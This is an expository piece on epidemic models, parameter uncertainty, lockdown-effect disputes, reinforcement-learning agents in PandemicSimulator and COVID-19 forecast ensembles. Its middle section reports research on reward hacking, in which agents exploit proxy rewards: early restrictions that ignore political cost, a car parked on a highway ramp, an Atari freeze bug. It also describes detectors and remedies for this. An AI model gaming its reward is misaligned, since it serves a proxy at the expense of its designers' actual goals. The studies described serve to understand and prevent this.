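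Large simulations require people to supply far more numbers in this way. CovidSim, the Imperial College code behind *Report 9*, has 940 input parameters. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021) write in *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* that the British government relied on it in part during March and April 2020. They found that 19 of the parameters influenced the results most, and that the code magnified uncertainty about these by up to 300%. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021), three accounted for half of the variation: the latent period, the delay before an infected person self-isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing.

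A parameter that strongly affects the output may be easy to estimate if its effect shows up in data officials already have. But the effectiveness of distancing can't show up in case counts from before distancing began, so early on a modeler has to guess it, even though it is one of the numbers that matter most in choosing a policy. Edeling and colleagues also found that the model's results differed substantially from what happened, and they argue that modelers need to examine the model's structure and the assumed scenarios as well as vary the inputs.

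### Three models of Santiago

Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani (2025), in *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data*, show how much the structure can matter. They fitted three models to weekly deaths in the first wave of COVID-19 in nine places: Bogotá, Chicago, Jakarta, London, Madrid, New York, Rio de Janeiro, Santiago de Chile and the South African province of Gauteng. All three models were SEIR models with ten age groups, and they differed only in how people's behavior changed:

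- The mobility model used Google's data on people's movements. It assumed that contacts fall with the square of mobility, so that half as much movement means a quarter as many contacts.
- The cautious-group model moved susceptible people into a separate, more careful group as reported deaths rose, and moved them back as they relaxed.
- The death-response model divided transmission by a number that grew with both recent and total deaths, much as the running case does with infections.

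All three models reproduced the general shape of the first wave, although they fit the end of it less well in Gauteng and Rio. The cautious-group model had the smallest average error in seven of the nine places. On a score that penalizes extra parameters, it did best in four places and the mobility model did best in five, because the mobility model had fewer parameters to fit. The other two models matched the timing and height of the peak better.

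Forecast accuracy did not clearly favor one model either. Gozzi and colleagues repeatedly fitted each model to the data up to a certain week, predicted the next four weeks, and compared the errors with those of a simple forecast that repeats the last observed number. Across all nine places, the median error was 0.64 times that of the simple forecast for the cautious-group model, 0.67 for the mobility model and 0.83 for the death-response model. The cautious-group model beat the simple forecast nearly 70% of the time, and the others about 60%.

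In London the three models gave an R0 of 2.54, 2.77 and 2.38, close enough that halving transmission would have left the early epidemic growing in every case. In Santiago they disagreed about whether it would:

| Model, fitted to Santiago | Average error, relative to average weekly deaths | R0, with 90% interval | R0 with transmission halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 24% | 4.20 (3.96–4.42) | 2.10 |
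| Cautious group | 25% | 1.87 (1.69–2.04) | 0.94 |
| Death response | 32% | 1.77 (1.59–1.97) | 0.89 |

The death-response model fits worse, but discarding it still leaves two estimates of the reproduction number, 4.20 from the mobility model and 1.87 from the cautious-group model. On a score that penalizes extra parameters, the mobility model has a 64% chance of being the best of the three and the cautious-group model 36%. The mobility model also had the better median forecast score in Santiago, but the difference was not statistically significant. To stop early growth, a ministry would aim to cut transmission by 76% if it used the mobility model and by 47% if it used the cautious-group model.

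The gap probably comes from the assumed link between movement and contacts. If the mobility data imply a very large drop in contacts, the model needs a high R0 to reproduce the deaths that occurred anyway. Gozzi and colleagues say researchers still don't know how to translate changes in mobility into changes in contacts.

The choice of model can also change the estimate, which is a different problem from the one with the three infectious periods. Gozzi and colleagues found no signs of practical non-identifiability within any of their models, over the range of parameters they explored. Each model, fitted to the data, gave a fairly narrow range for R0, but the ranges for the first two models don't overlap. An interval such as 3.96 to 4.42 assumes that the model's form is right, so it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty. Few researchers had looked for either problem in models of this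 kind. *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response* reports no known earlier study of identifiability in the data-driven behavioral models that followed the pandemic.

### Did lockdown do most of the work?

When governments impose several measures within days of each other, the data may not show which of them worked. Suppose R0 is 3 and three measures, the last of them a lockdown, together cut transmission by 80% within two weeks. Each might have cut it by about 42%, or the first two might have cut it by 5% each and the lockdown by 78%. Both accounts give the same reproduction number before the first measure and after the last, so they differ only during the two weeks in between. The delay from infection to death varies, which makes that difference harder to see in death counts. But if the government lifts the lockdown and keeps the other two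 measures, the reproduction number is about 1.0 in the first account and 2.7 in the second.

In 2020 a team led by Seth Flaxman at Imperial College London published an influential study in *Nature* that used deaths in 11 European countries up to early May to estimate the effects of five measures: advice on distancing, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events, and lockdown. The team reported that lockdown had an identifiable effect, cutting transmission by 81%, but that the other measures had come too close together for their effects to be separated. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state used the study in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

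In *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) reran the team's code and argued that the data could not support a separate estimate even for lockdown. The model assumed that a measure had the same effect in every country, except that the last measure in each country had an extra effect of its own. Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, and its last measure was a ban on public events. The model estimated that this ban cut transmission by 71% in Sweden and by less than 2% in the other ten countries.

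Soltesz and colleagues suspected that the model attributed most of the effect to whichever measure came last. To test this, they changed the Swedish dates in equally defensible ways. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on March 12 and of more than 50 on March 29, and either could count as the events ban. It moved high schools and universities online but kept schools for younger children open, which may or may not count as closing schools. They ran three versions, each with a different last measure, and each time the model attributed most of the effect to that measure.

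In a reply alongside the critique, Flaxman and colleagues wrote that their main conclusion was that the measures as a whole had brought the reproduction number below 1. They said they could not separate the effects of individual measures, except to conclude that lockdown had a stronger effect than the rest. They had made the model more flexible because later data showed more differences between countries.

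The two sides agree on most points. Soltesz and colleagues accept that the measures together reduced transmission, and Flaxman's team accepts that the effects of four of the five can't be separated. Flaxman's team makes an exception for lockdown, which is harder to defend because lockdown came last in most of the countries, and the Swedish runs suggest that the model attributes the reduction to whichever measure came last. Lockdown may still have had a strong effect, but these data and this model could not measure it.

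*Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data* makes a related criticism. The measures came so close together that the data largely could not determine how transmission in the model changed before lockdown. The model's estimates of those changes therefore depended on a built-in assumption that a few large changes were more likely than several small ones. The Imperial team had found that fatal infections in Britain kept rising until the eve of lockdown, while this paper's analysis of deaths suggested that they were already falling by then.

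### Searching with a single best fit

Suppose a ministry fits the SIR model to early cases and gets a seven-day infectious period and an R0 of 2. It then searches for the cheapest permanent cut in transmission that stops the epidemic from growing. It chooses exactly 50%, because in the simulator a smaller cut fails and a larger one costs more for no benefit. If the infectious period is really 14 days, the epidemic keeps growing until 6.3% of the population is infected at once, and 58% eventually catch the disease.

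In the earlier comparison of isolation with distancing, an error in R0 alone was harmless because the only goal was a low peak. Once the goal also counts the harm restrictions do, the best strictness depends on R0, and a search will remove any margin of safety that looks unnecessary under the best-fit parameters. Parameter error alone is then enough to cause model exploitation.

One remedy is to score each policy on every plausible parameter set. If the ministry requires a policy to work for all three infectious periods, it will choose a 67% cut. Under the daily cost formula from Müller and colleagues, this costs 2.8 times as much as the 42% cut that would be enough if the infectious period were five days. A ministry that finds this too expensive can instead give each parameter set a probability and minimize the average cost, including the cost of infections. *Modeling for COVID-19 college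 reopening decisions* describes how modelers at Cornell University checked infections under 2,000 plausible combinations of parameters when planning for autumn 2020. Scoring policies this way protects only against the possibilities that are included. For Santiago, parameter sets drawn from the mobility model alone would have contained no R0 near 1.87.

Outside measurements can narrow the set of parameters that fit the data. Contact tracers can estimate the infectious period from records of who infected whom and when, and blood tests on a random sample of people can reveal how many infections officials missed. Gallo and colleagues prove that, by their measure, observing one more quantity or learning one parameter from elsewhere never makes a model less identifiable. *Practical identifiability and parameter estimation of compartmental epidemiological models* (2024) notes that more data points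 can resolve practical non-identifiability, but resolving structural non-identifiability requires a different model or a newly observed quantity.

Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, propose an index for comparing how well data constrain different parameters. It is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the upper end of a parameter's confidence interval to the lower end. An interval of 5 to 14 days for the infectious period scores log10(14/5), or 0.45, and a tenfold range scores 1. In their simulations, the index generally fell as the data covered more of the epidemic. Counting infectious and recovered people as well as new cases substantially improved the estimates of how fast people became infectious and recovered. They caution that a narrow interval may still miss the true value.

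Modelers can also work out in advance which measurements would help most. In *Identifiability of parameters in mathematical models of SARS-CoV-2 infections in humans*, Ciupe and Tuncer (2022) did this for a model of the virus inside one person's body and found that measurements from early in the infection were essential.

A policy can serve as an experiment that reveals the infectious period. If the ministry cuts transmission by 67% for three weeks, infections will stay level if the infectious period is 14 days, fall to 37% of their starting level if it is seven days, or fall to 17% if it is five days. The ministry can then relax the rule to the strictness it needs. Starting with a 50% cut would also reveal the infectious period, but if it is 14 days, infections would double during those three weeks.

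For this to work, the ministry has to know how much the rule cuts transmission. Level infections could reflect a 14-day infectious period and a 67% cut, or a seven-day period and a 50% cut. Surveys of how many people each person meets can help distinguish these cases. The Flaxman dispute suggests another precaution: introducing or lifting measures several weeks apart, or on different dates in different regions, so that their effects don't overlap. Soltesz and colleagues expected that data from lifting measures might eventually make the separate effects identifiable.

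A search that uses a single set of parameters will never produce a policy that starts strict in order to learn. The infectious period is fixed in its simulator, so three weeks of extra restrictions would add disruption without providing new information. A search over many possible sets can produce such a policy, as long as the policy can change in response to observed cases.

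## What reinforcement learning agents did in pandemic simulators

In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) built a simulated town called PandemicSimulator, where an agent could learn when to tighten and loosen restrictions. Other researchers have since used it to study what agents do when the reward is wrong, and to test three remedies. Their experiments give good evidence about mistakes in the reward, but much less about mistakes in the simulated epidemic.

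### A town of 1,000 people

PandemicSimulator is an agent-based model. Its standard town has 1,000 people, who live in 300 homes and move hour by hour between offices, a school, a hospital, shops and hair salons. Children spend eight hours a day at school, five days a week. Adults visit a grocery store once a week and a hair salon once a month. The hospital has room for ten critically ill patients.

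Each type of location has its own contact rates. In a shop with 20 visitors, a rate of 0.3 between workers and visitors means that each worker meets six visitors an hour on average. Each contact with an infectious person carries a risk of infection, which averages 3% but varies from one infectious person to another. At the average risk, someone who has n such contacts in a day becomes infected with probability

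1 − (1 − 0.03)^n

With ten contacts, that is 26%. The model has no overall transmission rate β for a government to lower. Closing the school affects the epidemic by changing who meets whom.

The government chooses among five stages of restrictions, and each stage keeps the rules of the stages below it:

| Stage | Added rules | Cut in contact rates | Largest gathering (people at high risk) | Closed |
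|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No limit | Nothing |
| 1 | Stay home if sick, better hygiene | None | 50 (25) | Nothing |
| 2 | Masks | 30% | 25 (10) | School, hair salons |
| 3 | | 50% | None allowed | School, hair salons |
| 4 | | 70% | None allowed | Also offices and retail stores |

Each day the agent can move up a stage, move down a stage or stay where it is. It observes the current stage and a summary of test results and hospital cases, but not the true number of infections. The simulator tests only 2% of people without symptoms and 30% of people with symptoms each day. A second network, called the critic, estimates how well the agent is doing and does receive the true numbers, but it is used only during training.

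### What the reward counts

The agent's daily reward is

−0.4 × (critical patients above capacity / capacity) − 0.1 × (stage / 4)^1.5

with a further small penalty for changing stage. A day in stage 4 costs 0.1 and a day in stage 2 costs about 0.035. With ten places in the hospital, each critical patient beyond the tenth costs 0.04 a day, so a day of the strictest lockdown is worth the same as 2.5 patients over capacity.

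The formula does not penalize the first ten critical patients or count deaths, so the agent has no direct reason to keep infections low while the hospital has room. Miclo and colleagues gave their idealized government the same incentives, and its best policy was to let infections rise to the limit. Kompella and colleagues call their scale for the stages arbitrary and write that policymakers would need to replace it with real economic costs.

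### The learned policy

Kompella and colleagues trained the agent on simulated epidemics of 120 days and compared it with hand-written rules. The best of these rules moved to stage 4 once ten people were infected, stayed there for 30 days and then returned to normal in steps of ten days. Over 30 test epidemics, the learned policy did better on every measure they reported.

The policy's main advantage was that it responded to the epidemic instead of following a calendar. When reopening, it kept the town in stage 2, with the school closed, until the school could open without a large second wave. Around day 40, it also switched back and forth between stages 3 and 4, which no government could copy. It still did well when the team let it change stage only every three days, and its reward fell slightly with weekly changes. The policy also worked in a town of 10,000 people, although the agent had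 trained in a smaller one.

These results show that the training algorithm can find a good policy for this simulator. Whether the policy would work in a real town depends on how closely the simulator resembles one, and Kompella and colleagues did little to establish that.

### One number from Sweden

The team took the timing of the disease from published studies. It then adjusted one parameter, the average risk per contact, to match a single observation, that deaths in Sweden took about 30 days to peak. The team tried values from 1% to 3% and chose 3%, the highest, so a higher value might have fitted better. The contact rates for every location and the testing rates were the team's "best guess".

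The time to a peak is weak evidence of how easily a virus spreads, because it also depends on how common the infection is at the start. In the running example, an epidemic that starts with one infection per 10,000 people reaches any given level 16 days later than one that starts with one per 1,000. Even if the risk per contact could be worked out from the timing, we still couldn't tell whether transmission happens mostly in homes, schools or offices, and that determines how well each stage works.

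Kompella and colleagues chose Sweden because it had few restrictions, so the virus would have spread there more or less naturally. But Sweden did have some restrictions, and people there may have been careful without orders. The simulated people, by contrast, keep to their routine even when they are ill, unless the government intervenes. Once there are rules, they follow them 99% of the time, however long the rules last and however bad the epidemic is.

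These are the same kind of structural errors that distorted the value of policies in the earlier examples. The simulator attributes every sick person's staying home to Stage 1, though many would have stayed home anyway. It also treats Stage 4 as equally effective in its third month and its first week, so an agent can learn to rely on long or repeated lockdowns that a tired population would not follow.

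Kompella and colleagues presented their work as a proof of concept and wrote that they had calibrated the simulator mainly to show that it could be done. Before any real use, they wanted local experts to help fit it to the history of the community being modeled.

### Leaving out political cost

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used the simulator to study when reward hacking happens. Researchers had collected many examples of it, but according to the paper, nobody had studied this question systematically. Pan and colleagues trained agents on a proxy reward, scored them on a separate true reward, and repeated this with neural networks of different sizes. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

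In the pandemic task, the true reward combined health, the economy and the political cost of restrictions. One proxy left out the political cost. Agents with larger networks earned more of this proxy reward but less true reward.

The larger networks had learned to impose restrictions earlier, before intensive care units began to fill. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low, which was all the proxy rewarded. But the true reward penalized restricting people when there was little visible sign of an epidemic, because doing so might cause unrest. Above a certain size, the networks switched abruptly to the new behavior and the true reward dropped sharply, so extending the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted the drop.

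Whether the larger networks' policy was bad is debatable. Morris and colleagues recommended strong, early action, and this policy did well on both health and the economy. It scored worse only because of the political term, which is a number subtracted from the score. The simulated residents never protest or stop complying. A government that expected the public to accept early restrictions might reasonably prefer the larger networks' policy. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a more capable agent got better at what the designers had specified at the expense of what they had left out.

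The second pandemic proxy, which included all three costs but gave health too little weight, did not cause the same damage. An agent with this proxy is still penalized when people fall ill, whereas an agent whose reward omits political cost can ignore that cost without penalty. In a traffic task, however, a proxy that penalized lane changes too lightly did lead to a lower true reward.

Pan and colleagues tested nine proxies in four environments:

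| Environment | Proxies tested | Proxies that lowered the true reward | Of these, with a sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin for a diabetes patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the traffic tasks, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded a high average speed. Small networks let their cars merge onto the highway, while large ones parked a car on the ramp. This kept the average speed high because the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down, but the few cars behind the parked one never arrived.

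Checking beforehand that the proxy correlated with the true reward would not have caught most of these failures, because the two were positively correlated in nearly every case, even for fully trained agents. Pan and colleagues also gave the agent in the pandemic task better information by raising the rate of random testing, but its proxy reward stayed about the same and its true reward fell slightly.

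The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing an agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted network. One of them had labeled six of the 13 pandemic policies as problematic. They scored each detector by how often it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where chance would give 50%. Two detectors that averaged the difference in choices over the whole epidemic scored 45% and 60%. A third, which used the gap between the largest and smallest differences, scored 88%, probably because the problematic policies stood out mainly on certain days. That detector scored only 57% on one of the traffic tasks, so a designer could not have known in advance which detector to trust.

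### Staying close to familiar policies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observed that designers pick a proxy because it works for the behavior they have in mind. Average speed is a good measure of traffic flow as long as people drive normally, but not when a car parks on the ramp, which drivers hardly ever do. They therefore let the agent raise the proxy reward but penalized it for moving away from a base policy. For the pandemic, they trained the base policy to imitate a mixture of hand-written rules and strategies that governments had used.

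They proved a limit on how badly this can go. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under the base policy, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's. Suppose that on 5% of days, the base policy has restrictions in force while hospitals are nearly empty. An otherwise identical new policy that does this on 10% of days has a χ² of about 0.05, and one that does it on half of all days has a χ² of about 4.3.

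If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8, a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation with a χ² divergence of 1 from the base policy is guaranteed to raise the true reward by at least half a standard deviation. If the same proxy gain requires a χ² divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25 standard deviations, so the true reward may fall. The guarantee applies only to policies that do nothing the base policy never does.

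A simpler penalty, common in training language models, compares only the actions two policies would choose in the same situation. In an epidemic, this can miss large differences between policies. A policy that is slightly more likely than the base policy to raise the stage each day makes nearly the same choices but may spend most of the year in stage 4.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the two approaches in the pandemic task. The scores are true rewards, and each is the median of five training runs:

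| How the agent was trained | True reward |
|---|---|
| To imitate the base policy | −12.26 |
| On the proxy alone | −29.57 |
| On the proxy, with actions close to the base policy's | −12.20 |
| On the proxy, with situations close to the base policy's | −10.24 |
| On the true reward | −2.65 |

Training on the proxy reward alone produced a far worse policy than imitation. Keeping the agent's actions close to the base policy's prevented the damage but gained almost nothing. There was a real improvement when the situations it encountered were kept close instead, but this closed only about a fifth of the gap between imitation and training on the true reward. A penalty for departing from past practice rules out policies very different from it, even when they would be much better.

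The two penalized scores also somewhat overstate what a designer could expect in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't choose that way, and the choice can matter a lot. When the penalty compared situations and actions together, halving its strength lowered the score from −11.17 to −27.16. A version that compared only situations was less sensitive, with a median between −10.7 and −12.6 over a hundredfold range of strengths.

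### Correcting the reward, or preparing for the worst one

The other two remedies change the reward itself. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) trained an agent on the proxy, then had a judge compare pairs of simulated epidemics, one from the agent and one from a reference policy, and say which went better. An algorithm learned a correction to the proxy from these answers. When the proxy had ranked a pair wrongly, the algorithm tended to lower the reward for the worse epidemic rather than raise it for the better one, on the theory that reward hacking usually comes from rewarding something too much. The agent then trained on the corrected reward, and the cycle repeated.

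In their pandemic runs, the agent trained on the uncorrected proxy kept restrictions high even when infections were low. That is harder to defend than the early action Pan and colleagues had seen, although both agents' rewards omitted the same cost.

After two rounds of corrections to its reward, the pandemic agent did substantially better than agents trained with competing methods, including the penalty from Laidlaw and colleagues. New agents trained from the start on the corrected reward did nearly as well as those trained on the true one. The method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also repaired a proxy that penalized critical cases 20 times too lightly.

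The judge in these experiments was the true reward function, with some random errors added to its answers. Each round of the pandemic task compared each of 79 epidemics from one policy with each of 79 from the other, for a total of 6,241 comparisons. A person who took a minute over each comparison would need more than 100 hours per round. Human judges might also disagree about how much political cost matters, whereas the simulated judge always applied the same formula.

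Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, need no judge. They assume that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation to the proxy, and they train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. This leads to a sharper version of the earlier guarantee:

true gain ≥ r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

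Now only changes in behavior that do nothing for the proxy lower the bound. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² of 1, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. With a χ² of 4, the bound barely changes and remains negative, at about −0.24.

In the pandemic simulator, Liu and colleagues trained their agent with an assumed correlation of 0.7. They then scored each policy on 1,000 randomly drawn rewards at each of several correlations. Across a wide range of correlations, their agent had a higher average reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' agent, and its results varied less.

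A second version of the method assumes that the designers know every feature that matters and are unsure only of the weights. It performed best at some correlations, but did worse when the true reward included features missing from the proxy. The proxy left out political cost, so this version is weakest against the kind of mistake that caused the original problem.

### A wrong reward and a wrong epidemic

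An agent's score in training can differ from what its policy would achieve in reality for two reasons, and the total error is their sum:

(proxy reward in the simulator − true reward in the simulator) + (true reward in the simulator − true reward in reality)

The first part comes from a wrong reward and the second from wrong dynamics. Pan and colleagues measured the first, and the three remedies reduce it. All four studies assume PandemicSimulator is accurate, which sets the second part to zero. The score of −2.65 for an agent trained on the true reward is therefore what a good agent can achieve in the simulated town. The same policy could score very differently in Austin, Texas, whose data Pan and colleagues used for their town.

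The second part can be large even when the reward is exactly right. In the earlier comparison of isolation with distancing, the ministry wanted the lowest peak, and its simulator scored policies by their peak. The ministry still chose the wrong policy because the simulator left out transmission before symptoms.

Correcting the reward wouldn't have helped that ministry. A judge comparing its simulated epidemics would also have preferred isolation, since it gave the lower peak in every one. Preparing for the worst plausible reward wouldn't have helped either, because it also leaves the simulated epidemic unchanged. The penalty for unfamiliar situations might help, because a simulator is more likely to be accurate in situations that real governments have faced, where someone could have checked it. But Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the penalty for this purpose.

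Pan and colleagues did find one case of an agent exploiting its simulator. In the Atari game, they rewarded the agent for keeping a plane in the air while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, and collected a high reward for doing nothing. The remedy is to fix the game, since the programmers never meant this to be possible. Anyone watching the screen would notice such a bug, but an agent that relied on a simulator's assumption of 99% compliance in the third month of a lockdown would look as if it had found a good policy.

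A direct test would be to train an agent in one simulator and score it, with the same reward, in another that has a different structure. The second simulator could have residents who become careful when hospitals fill up and tire of rules after a few weeks. This would take little computing, as training in PandemicSimulator took about four hours on a single processor core. None of the five studies ran such a test. Kompella and colleagues came closest with their test in a town of 10,000, which had more homes and shops but the same disease and the same obedient residents.

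The second simulator would also have to be independent of the first. Suppose researchers train an agent in a world model, a simulator learned from data, and the data come from an older simulator. If they test the policy in the older simulator, a good result is evidence that the policy doesn't exploit the world model's learning errors. It is much weaker evidence that the policy would work in a real epidemic. If the older simulator leaves out some response of real people, the world model can't learn it, and a policy that depends on the omission will do well in both simulators.

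Using a language model as the policymaker would complicate this kind of testing. A network trained from scratch in PandemicSimulator learns only from the simulated town, while a language model has probably been trained on a lot of text about COVID-19, including which measures people later judged a success. That training could protect it from some of a simulator's errors. But a good result on a simulated first wave may partly reflect what the model learned from that text, and it would have no such information about a new disease.

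## What combining several models does and does not protect against

Testing a policy in a second simulator is useful only if that simulator makes different mistakes from the first. Similarly, the benefit of combining models depends on how much their mistakes differ. The CDC produced its main COVID-19 and influenza forecasts from an ensemble, which is a set of models whose outputs are combined or compared.

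### How a forecast hub works

The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020. Two years later it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Teams could use any method, but they all had to predict the same things, such as the number of COVID-19 deaths California would report next week. For each death forecast, a team submitted 23 quantiles. The 0.9 quantile is the number the team thinks the outcome has a 90% chance of staying below. The 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles are the ends of the team's 95% prediction interval.

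The hub combined submissions one quantile at a time. It used the average at first, then switched in July 2020 to the median, which a single extreme submission can hardly change.

To compare forecasts, evaluators use the interval score:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome misses the interval)

Here l and u are the ends of the interval, and α is the chance the team gave to an outcome outside it. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 50% interval from 40 to 60 when the outcome is 30. The width adds 20 to the score and the miss adds 4 × 10, for a total of 60. An interval from 20 to 80 would also have scored 60, all of it from the width. Lower scores are better, so a team gains nothing by pretending to be more or less certain than it is. The weighted interval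 score combines all 11 intervals with the error of the median. Evaluators usually divide it by the score of a baseline that repeats the latest weekly number. They also check coverage, how often the outcomes fall inside the intervals.

### Deaths, cases and scenarios

Cramer and colleagues compared 28 models over 79 weeks, ending in October 2021. The ensemble's error was 39% below the baseline's, and the best single model's was 37% below. The margin was small, but nobody could have known beforehand which single model would do best, and nine of the others failed to beat the baseline. The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, yet it ranked in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Its 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time, while those of three models did so less than 35% of the time.

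The ensemble did much worse when the epidemic changed direction. Models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, and a median can't correct an error that most of the models make in the same direction. In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes.

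Case forecasts were even worse. Forecasters could use rising cases to anticipate rising deaths, but they had no routine data that gave the same warning of rising cases. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. At state level, only seven of 22 teams' models beat the baseline. As the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves grew, the 95% intervals contained the reported number of cases less than half the time. The CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, reported cases fell outside the ensemble's 95% interval in most places, even one week ahead. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* similarly found that the ensemble's case forecasts were no better than the baseline three and four weeks ahead.

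The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub projected what would happen under stated assumptions, months ahead instead of weeks. A typical round had four scenarios, which might combine two levels of vaccine uptake with two levels of transmissibility for a new variant, for example. Four to nine teams took part in each round.

The scenario hub also combined models differently, by averaging their probabilities rather than their quantiles. This method is called the linear opinion pool. Suppose one model predicts 100 to 200 deaths and another predicts 400 to 500. Averaging their quantiles gives 250 to 350, which overlaps neither prediction. Averaging their probabilities gives a range from just over 100 to just under 500, which reflects the disagreement between the models.

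Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, found that the scenarios stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks, until an unanticipated variant took over. In weeks when the scenario assumptions roughly held, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the actual case count 79% of the time, compared with 40% for the typical single model. But the ensemble's central projection correctly showed only 24% of increases in cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

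The hub missed the timing and size of the Delta wave, even though its scenarios had covered the variant's true transmissibility. Howerton and colleagues suspect, among other causes, that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people had become less cautious during the early-summer lull. The scenarios for those rounds varied vaccination and transmissibility, but not waning protection or caution. The hub projected the first Omicron wave much better, perhaps because early data from South Africa had informed the scenarios.

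### Recent seasons and AI-built models

In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten seasons of forecasts and found that no type of model was consistently the best, but the CDC's ensemble was among the top performers every year. That includes 2022–23, when the ensemble ranked fifth, according to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*.

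Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, tested six ways of giving more weight to models with a better recent record. In each of three seasons, at least one of them beat the plain median, but it was seldom the same one. An average weighted by the previous two weeks' accuracy had 20% less error than the median for national admissions in 2024–25. In 2022–23, the same method had more than twice the median's error. Frutos and colleagues think the plain median may be the better choice until one method wins consistently.

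Turning points are still difficult to forecast. In England in the winter of 2024–25, 90% prediction intervals mostly contained close to 90% of the observed values, but coverage fell in mid-November because influenza admissions rose earlier than expected (*Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*).

AI systems now write forecasting models. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, Aygün and colleagues (2025) had a language model generate forecasting programs while a search algorithm looked for the ones that scored best. On past data for the 2024–25 season, the resulting forecasts had 11% less error than the CDC's COVID-19 ensemble.

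Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, traced virtually all of that gain to a flaw in the test, which was in effect a simulator of live forecasting that left out reporting delays. Hospitals correct their counts for weeks afterwards. The CDC's ensemble had worked from the early, unreliable counts, while the AI-written program received the corrected ones. The two performed exactly equally where the latest count later changed by 1% or less, but the program was 31% better where it changed by more than a quarter.

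A revised system then competed live in the 2025–26 season, combining several AI-written models. It matched or beat the CDC's ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026, *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*). Bracher and Funk note that it topped the leaderboard for all three. *Chronos-2* (2026), a general-purpose model for forecasting any kind of time series, was also competitive with the European hub's ensemble at short range and better at longer range.

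In that test, *Chronos-2* used only past infection numbers. Forecasts made this way may be the best guide to next month's admissions, but a ministry can't use them to work out what a school closure would do.

### Why averaging can't remove a shared error

Suppose n models each have an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. To get the variance of their average, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, then divide by n²:

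[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²]/n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

As the number of models, n, grows, the variance from their separate errors shrinks, but the variance from their shared errors, ρσ², stays the same. The table gives the variance of the average as a fraction of one model's variance.

| Number of models | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 62.5% | 92.5% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 91% |
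| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 90.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 50% | 90% |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of models leaves at least half the variance of a single model, so the typical error falls by at most 29%. Averaging just two models with independent errors would also reduce it by 29%.

The formula assumes that errors average out to zero over many forecasts. If every model leaves out the same process, they may all be wrong in the same direction every time, and averaging won't remove that shared error. Behavioral feedback is the obvious candidate, since only seven of the 28 death models and three of the 26 case models assumed that people's behavior would change. Leaving it out can make forecasts much less accurate. In *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026), forecasts two to four weeks ahead had about half the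 error when language models predicted people's contacts as when the model used mobility data.

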